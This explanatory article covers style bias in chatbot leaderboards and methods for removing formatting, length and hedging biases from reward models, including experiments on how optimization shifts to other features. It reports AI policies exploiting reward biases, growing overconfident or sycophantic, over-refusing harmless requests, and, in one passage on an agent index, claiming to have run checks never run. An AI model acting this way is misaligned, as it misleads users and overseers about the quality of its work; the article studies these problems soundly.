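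In May 2026 Arena added a correction for an advantage that resembles a style effect. In some conversations two new models take over partway through, and a model did better if the earlier answers came from its own company. There was a hint of this in the 2025 data, where Gemini models did better in later rounds when the preceding answer was also Gemini's. Users who have just chosen one company's style may like more of it, or a model may continue more smoothly from text that resembles its own.

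Andy Liu (2026) independently analyzed the July 2025 data to test how well style alone predicts a vote. He used 11 features, including word count, bold text, bullets, hedging and flattery. His regression scored a random winning case higher than a random losing one 65.6% of the time. For models with nearly equal win rates, this fell to 58.5%, compared with 53% for a prediction based on which models were competing. Liu concludes that formatting decides close contests, but that is too strong, because the regression predicts these votes only somewhat better than chance and its features can also reflect content.

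#### Which models Arena will list

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, bars the approach that Meta used. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use, except that a company may have a score published up to two weeks before release if it confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

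A company can still tune the model it releases to voters' tastes and choose the model's system prompt on the Arena, which can include instructions to use bullet points or a friendly tone. But the rank at least belongs to a model that people can get.

Singh and colleagues had asked for a cap on private variants, perhaps three at a time, and for the permanent publication of every private score. Arena's policy includes neither, though Arena did grant their request for a public list of retired models. Companies may test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before the test is complete. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after release. This helps with scores raised by luck, but not with a variant chosen for its style. Arena also shares conversations from private tests with the companies to help them improve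 their models.

### Style effects on Scale AI's leaderboard

Scale AI set stricter rules for sharing data when it launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025. It promises not to share the votes behind its rankings with outside parties, and to withhold similar data for 60 days. This gives developers less data for learning what these voters prefer, though general preferences, such as for long answers, are already known.

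The preference for longer answers was strong. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Ties make up part of the remainder. These are raw rates, so they also reflect any other advantages the longer answers had.

The table shows how some ranks changed when Scale AI controlled for one feature at a time, then for all three.

| Model | No control | Length | Markdown | Loading time | All three |
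|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Length had the largest effect on the Gemini models, which wrote the longest answers on the leaderboard. The result for extended thinking shows that it can be hard to choose what to control for. Reasoning before answering takes time, so a control for loading time may remove some of the credit for a better answer, if reasoning improved it, along with any credit users gave for the wait itself.

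### Checking claims and tracking tasks

In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that checks whether answers are true but doesn't adjust for style. "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," Arena writes in its account of the method. Arena worries that a stylish answer may hide errors, which is reasonable because Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed many errors in assertive text.

The method takes a sample of battles and extracts the claims in each answer that a web search could settle. Search agents, which are language models that look things up, estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win. Arena then fits one score per model to the votes and the factual comparisons together, by minimizing

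(1 − w) × error in predicting votes + w × error in predicting factual results

plus a small penalty that keeps the scores from becoming extreme. The standard setting is w = 0.25.

Arena checked more than 2 million claims and judged 87% of those in ordinary chat to be true. Preference and factuality were only weakly positively correlated across models. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as w increased. OpenAI and Grok models generally held steady or gained, while Claude and Gemini models held steady or fell.

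Unlike style control, this adjustment does not penalize formatting that helps the reader. But accuracy is only one part of quality. Because the method averages over claims, an answer with nine true claims and one false one loses to an answer with a single true claim. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful answer, and only voters can penalize it for being useless. Arena's help page, *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), calls the checking "very pedantic". The default ranking does not use the adjustment, so readers have to switch it on.

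For agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, Arena has moved away from paired votes altogether. Arena (2026) describes a leaderboard, launched in June, that assigns models to sessions at random and compares what happens in them. It started with five signals:

- whether the user marked the task a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after a correction
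- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that does not exist

Random assignment prevents stronger models from getting easier tasks, but it doesn't control for style. The first three signals depend on how the user reacts, so a confident, well-formatted report can win approval for poor work. The last two come from the computer's own record, which bold text doesn't affect, but they cover only a narrow part of doing a task well.

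Arena has since revised several of these signals, and in October 2026 it added an Alignment Index based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models. The index measures failures such as an agent claiming to have run checks that it never ran. A user who believes such a claim may well mark the task as a success.

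## Removing style from a reward, and where the pressure goes

Style control corrects a ranking after people have voted, but a developer training a policy needs a reward that doesn't rise with bullets or confident wording. Researchers have tried changing the reward model's training data, its training objective and its finished scores, and each approach can sharply reduce a measured bias. But few studies have thoroughly checked whether a policy trained on the corrected reward writes better answers.

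### Deleting formatted answers

The simplest remedy is to throw out every training pair that contains the unwanted format. When Zhang and colleagues did this for bold text and lists in UltraFeedback, they lost 57% of the pairs. The reward model trained on the rest was close to neutral in the removal test, choosing the bold version 49% of the time and the list version 52.5%. But its accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, fell 4 to 8 points in each of the four categories.

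Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the smaller dataset, but the deleted 57% of pairs were not a random sample. Models tend to use lists for instructions, advice and comparisons, so the deletion probably removed much of what the reward model could have learned about such answers. Training on a random 43% of the original data would have shown how much of the loss came from size alone.

Deletion may not even protect the policy, since the one trained against the filtered reward model in the injection experiments still wrote more lists.

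### Separating style from quality during training

A second method keeps all the data and gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score q and a style score s. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from ODIN, a 2024 method for length bias. The sum of the two scores has to explain the votes, so for a winner w and a loser l the usual penalty becomes

ranking penalty = −log [1 / (1 + e^−((q_w + s_w) − (q_l + s_l)))]

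A second penalty pushes the influence of formatting out of q and into s. It uses a simple count for each answer, such as the number of bold words or list items:

correlation penalty = |corr(q, count)| − corr(s, count)

The first term is smallest when the quality score has no correlation with the count in either direction. The second rewards the style score for following the count closely. Training then minimizes

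ranking penalty + λ × (correlation penalty for winners + correlation penalty for losers)

where λ sets how much the separation matters. Afterwards the developer keeps q and discards s. (The paper says that it evaluates the style score, apparently a slip, since that is the score it ties to formatting.)

This penalty can fail because bold text is so rare. The training program computes the correlation over a small batch of answers, and the correlation is undefined if none of them has bold text. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs by whether they contained the format and skipped the penalty for batches where no answer did.

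The table shows results with λ = 0.2. The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench after the researchers dropped test pairs in which only one answer had the format.

| Training | Chose bold | Chose list | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
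| Two scores, bold only, no grouping | 53.5% | not reported | 81.5% | 60.9% | 70.7% | 77.6% |
| Two scores, bold only, grouped | 52.5% | not reported | 97.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% | 87.3% |
| Two scores, bold and lists, grouped | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Without grouping, the method reduced the preference for bold text but did more damage than deletion, lowering accuracy on ordinary chat by nearly 17 points. With grouping, the damage almost disappeared and accuracy on reasoning rose. Grouping mattered less for lists, which are far more common than bold text.

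However, a correlation of zero overcorrects when better answers also tend to contain more lists. Suppose quality and the use of lists each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. The score uncorrelated with lists is then quality − 0.3 × lists, which marks an answer down for a list even when its content is unchanged. The corrected models in the table didn't penalize formatting, since they still chose the formatted version slightly more than half the time. They might with a larger λ or a feature more closely tied to quality.

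Zhang and colleagues used a corrected reward model to re-rank existing chat models, which moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up two places and Llama 3 70B down three, but they did not train a policy against it. Policies trained with ODIN have had mixed results. According to Lamparth and colleagues, ODIN's developers found that these policies scored better than ordinary ones at the same answer length. A second group found no advantage over an uncorrected policy, with 28% wins against 31% losses. In a third group's test, the ODIN policy ended up worse than the model it had started from, so the training may simply have failed.

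### Adding pairs that isolate the feature

A few hundred counterfactual pairs were enough to create a preference for bold text, and similar pairs can help remove one. Bharadwaj and colleagues added such pairs to a reward model's training data to break the link between a feature and winning. On average, the model went from disagreeing with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs to disagreeing on 32.5%.

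That removes about a sixth of the disagreement. The rest is not all bias, because the human votes are noisy. The method also requires someone to name each unwanted feature and write examples of it.

CROME, a 2026 method, asks a language model which qualities should decide a comparison and builds extra training pairs around them, so nobody has to name the style features to remove. Lamparth and colleagues report that a policy trained with a CROME reward model won 59.9% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 52.4% for one trained with an uncorrected reward model. Its answers were about 4% shorter. When the same reward model picked the best of several drafts, the chosen answers refused harmless requests slightly more often, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. The win rates have no error ranges, and part of the gain could come from the style preferences of GPT-4-style judges.

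### Projecting a bias out of the reward model

Fein and colleagues leave the reward model's training alone and edit its activation, the list of numbers h that it computes for an answer just before the final score. To find the part of h that represents hedging, they run the model on the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and take the difference between the averages:

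p = average h for hedged answers − average h for direct answers, rescaled to length 1

They then remove that direction from the activation of every new answer:

h_new = h − α (p · h) p

The dot product p · h measures how much of the hedging direction the answer contains, and α sets how much of it to remove. Most of the experiments use α = 1, which removes all of it. To remove several biases together, the researchers first adjust the directions to be at right angles to each other so they don't overlap.

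The effect on the score is simple if the final layer multiplies the activation by a list of weights v and adds up the results. The new score is then

old score − α (p · h)(p · v)

so the projection subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of hedging. When the reward model penalizes hedging, p · v is negative and the subtraction gives the lost points back.

After the correction, all five reward models still scored the direct version higher on questions where they had ranked the correct answer first, but now scored the hedged version higher on questions where they had not. Before the correction, the Skywork Llama model had chosen the direct version almost every time in both cases. The activation already contained information about when to be confident, but the penalty for hedging had outweighed it. The fact that a single direction carried so much of the penalty also supports the separate-feature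 account, because random errors would not share a direction.

The correction reduced accuracy only slightly. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after removing the hedging direction. It fell to 69.3% after removing length, and was the same after removing a preference for answers in a certain position in a list of options, or all three together. The largest average loss was therefore 0.8 points. Fein and colleagues count a loss of up to 5 points as acceptable, which is generous, since 5 points separate the top five models on that benchmark.

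The hedging direction also worked on text unlike the stock phrase used to define it. When the original and corrected models chose different RewardBench 2 answers, GPT-5.1 judged that the corrected models' choices expressed more uncertainty. It did not judge whether that uncertainty was justified.

BiasReducer works on the reward model's internal representations too, but first sets aside the side effects that many kinds of rewrite share.

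#### Biases that one direction does not capture

The projection works badly when a bias and a useful signal lie along the same direction. Fein and colleagues tried it on sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. The projection could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. They group the preference for a particular language model's prose with sycophancy. That preference is mixed up with content and may have different sources on different prompts, so a single direction is unlikely to represent it.

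#### Removing too much

Even a bias that has a direction can be overcorrected. Fein and colleagues varied α in the test where reward models scored low, medium and high confidence labels. The table shows the correlation between the label a model scored highest and whether the model had picked the correct answer.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
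| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the larger Qwen model and cut it by nearly two-thirds for the Skywork Llama model. The Skywork model's preference for a confidence label had contained real information, which the projection removed along with the bias. At α = 1.5, almost nothing useful was left in any of the models. A developer who copied the best setting from one reward model to another could easily make the second one worse.

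Training a reward model not to favour long answers can bias it against them. The developers of the Skywork and Allen Institute models curated their data to stop the models from favouring long answers. Fein and colleagues tested the effect on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 170 words, padded versions of those answers of about 480 words, and wrong answers of about 180 words. Several of the newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

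Shinoda and colleagues' length correction produced the same trade-off in one model, FsfairX. Its accuracy rose on RM-Bench's hard pairs by about as much as it fell on the easy ones, so the average over the two only went from 69% to 70%.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Errors can also move from one feature to another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: a developer removes one bias from the reward, and optimization then raises a different feature. Their basic model of a correction is a subtraction,

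corrected reward = reward − g × feature

To find g, the developer fits a linear regression of the reward on all the features of interest, using a test set of answers, and takes the coefficient for the unwanted feature. On that test set, the corrected reward has a coefficient of exactly zero for the unwanted feature, and the other coefficients don't change. The method guarantees this result, so checking the same test set afterwards will always show success.

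A trained policy responds to more than these coefficients. By the feature-shift formula derived earlier, the average change in features is the covariance matrix times the reward weights, divided by the penalty strength β. Take an invented example in which length and confidence each have variance 1. Their correlation is −0.4, because hedges take up space and so longer answers tend to sound less sure. The reward gives length a weight of 0.5 and confidence a weight of 0.3, and β is 1. Training then shifts the two features by

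length: 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.38

confidence: 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

Now the developer removes the length bias, or goes further and turns it into a penalty:

| Reward weight on length | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (original bias) | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0 (bias removed) | −0.12 | 0.30 |
| −0.5 (length penalized) | −0.62 | 0.50 |

Removing the length bias triples the shift in confidence, although the reward for confidence is unchanged. The length bias had limited confidence by favouring longer, more hedged answers. Two biases that partly cancel can therefore do less harm together than either would alone.

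#### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether average quality changed and whether any unwanted feature other than the one the developer targeted changed.

| Average quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
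| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome can also depend on the test set g came from. A correction fitted to people's votes and one fitted to an LLM judge's votes may fall in different cells, even with the same reward model and starting policy.

#### Why a fixed test set cannot tell them apart

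The paper's main theorem is that no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful mitigation from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. The paper proves this with an example in which the reward is the sum of three features, length, confidence and quality, and only quality matters to the user. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence + quality.

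The developer could apply this reward to any of four starting models, whose answers differ only in how length goes together with the other two features. Removing a weight of 1 from length changes average confidence by minus the length–confidence covariance, divided by β, and changes average quality in the same way. With β = 1 and all variances equal to 1:

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
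|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The proof allows any small positive number in place of 0.25. The test set, the original reward, the corrected reward and the true quality of every test answer are identical in all four rows, so any score computed from them is too, whether it measures accuracy, win rate or the leftover correlation with length. Adding more test questions of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the rows, and neither does knowing perfectly which test answers are good.

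The paper's definition of substitution covers any change, so it includes the second and third rows, where confidence falls along with length. A rise in confidence as length falls would be more worrying, and it is easy to produce. Reversing the sign of the length–confidence correlation makes confidence rise by 0.5 in both rows without affecting the changes in quality.

The theorem also requires the test answers to come from a source other than the starting model. If the developer draws them from that model and knows β, they can estimate what the trained policy will do by weighting each answer by e^(score/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, as it did when bold text spread in the online training experiments.

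The theorem proves that misleading cases exist but not how common they are, so it doesn't imply that benchmark scores are useless. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study that trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against each. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The benchmark is therefore useful for choosing between reward models, but the correlation is too weak to confirm that one correction worked.

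Accuracy tests also don't detect changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score doesn't change which response wins each comparison, but it affects a policy trained on those scores in the same way as doubling the KL penalty. Subtracting a feature from the reward usually changes the scale too, so a policy that looks less biased after a correction may only have moved less from its starting point.

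A companion theorem states that measuring the two trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by the policies' average quality and features. The practical difficulty is measuring quality, which the reward model was meant to do.

### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in real training runs. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward model was the Skywork Llama model that Fein and colleagues tested. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for 600 steps per run.

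They tested the policies on MMLU, where the model picks one of four options, and on TriviaQA, where it writes an answer and gives the probability that the answer is right. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the written answers. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
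| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |

At the highest penalty, answers were 17% shorter than with no penalty, the model was slightly more confident, and it got far fewer trivia questions right. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were correct. Given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence 65% of the time, down from 72%. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked without side effects. These problems did not appear in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused them.

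The gap between the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, though the paper describes the policy as driven into overconfidence.

Lamparth and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Reward models score hedged answers lower, and hedges take up tokens, so a length penalty adds to the pressure on the policy to drop them. But the experiment doesn't show that pressure toward confidence caused the wrong answers. The policy may instead have learned to answer too hastily, which would make the loss of accuracy closer to overcorrection and the extra confidence a side effect. Repeating the runs with the hedging direction projected out of the reward model would help separate the two explanations, because if accuracy still fell, confidence would not be the cause.

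The penalty was also large relative to the bias there was to remove. With λ = 0, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, partly because a 256-token cap left little room. At λ = 8, an answer 100 tokens shorter gains 8 points, which on the Bradley-Terry scale means odds of about 3,000 to 1 in its favour. A developer who estimated g from data would probably have subtracted much less. At λ = 4, the changes are in the same direction, but the intervals overlap with those at λ = 0.

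The result comes from one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The four seeds varied considerably, with an interval of 29% to 52% for trivia accuracy. The researchers found no clear change in sycophancy, but they did not check whether the penalized policies refused more questions. They also did not count bold text or lists, so we still don't know whether a length penalty pushes a policy toward heavier formatting. It could, since bold text adds almost no length.

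#### Other signs of substitution

Substitution requires unwanted features to be correlated with each other, and there is good evidence that some are. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that took the poster's side were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post. A correction for length could therefore change how often a model flatters its users.

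Another group applied a length penalty of the same form in PPO, with three policies. Quality still declined late in training, this time with over-cautious refusals. The group gave examples but did not count refusals with and without the penalty, so this is only weak evidence that refusals replaced length as the problem.

A reward model's biases can shift before any policy trains against it. OffsetBias, for example, preferred lists more strongly after debiasing. This doesn't meet the definition of substitution, because the change is in the reward model, but a policy trained against that model can gain more reward by using lists.

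### Re-testing published corrections

In a second experiment, Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections for length. One is the projection by Fein and colleagues. The other, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length over many answers and subtracts that curve from the reward. Five reward models each picked the best of 64 drafts written by a small Llama model.

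Across all prompts, the calibration cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n only compares drafts for the same prompt. Among those drafts, the average magnitude of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and for most of the models the correlation was now negative, meaning shorter drafts tended to score higher. The calibration had removed a pattern between prompts, such as some questions having both longer answers and higher scores, but had disturbed the comparison between drafts that best-of-n relies on.

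The table shows how often the answers chosen after each correction beat those chosen before it, in length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval.

| Reward model | Projection | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 46.2% | 48.7% |

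Most of the effects are small. The projection helped four models and clearly hurt the fifth, which already favoured shorter drafts. The calibration helped two, hurt two and left one about the same. It also lowered the Allen Institute model's accuracy on school mathematics from 71.5% to 67.9%. The comparison may favour the projection, because the projection's paper shares three authors with this one and the researchers did not tune the calibration for each model. Even so, the results are a good reason to measure bias among answers to the same prompt. The two-score method's correlation penalty also pools answers to different prompts, though its good results in the removal test suggest this did little harm there.

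Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the reviewers' own re-test. Twelve others measured answers after optimization and found an improvement, but did not report enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the optimized answers sounded, even though a length correction is likely to change this.

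This finding is about missing evidence, and many of the corrections may have worked as their developers say. The standard is also hard to meet because it requires a measure of true quality and a full list of unwanted features, and a developer who had both would have less need for a reward model.

### How to check a correction

Most developers can still run the tests that Lamparth and colleagues recommend. The main one is to optimize against each of the two rewards, original and corrected, by best-of-n or a short training run, and compare the resulting answers. The comparison should cover at least quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. They also suggest counting formatting and hedges. The judge of quality should not use the same criteria as the reward, or it will give high scores to the same answers.

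Because the theorem depends on the starting model, they advise repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families. Developers should also report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, so that a change in scale isn't mistaken for a change in bias, and try fitting the correction to judgments from more than one source, such as people and an LLM judge.

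If quality falls, the next step is to apply only part of the correction:

partly corrected reward = reward − c × g × feature, with c between 0 and 1

If some value of c gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information. The experiments with α above are a sweep of this kind on a reward model's confidence labels, and their results differed between models.

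A developer still has to decide which features to track, and some are hard to guess. Lamparth and colleagues cite an automated search for biases in the same Skywork model they used for training. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured 10 that a strong language model judged undesirable, including invented quotations from named officials and triple spaces between words. Passing every recommended test would show only that optimization had not shifted to any feature on the developer's list.
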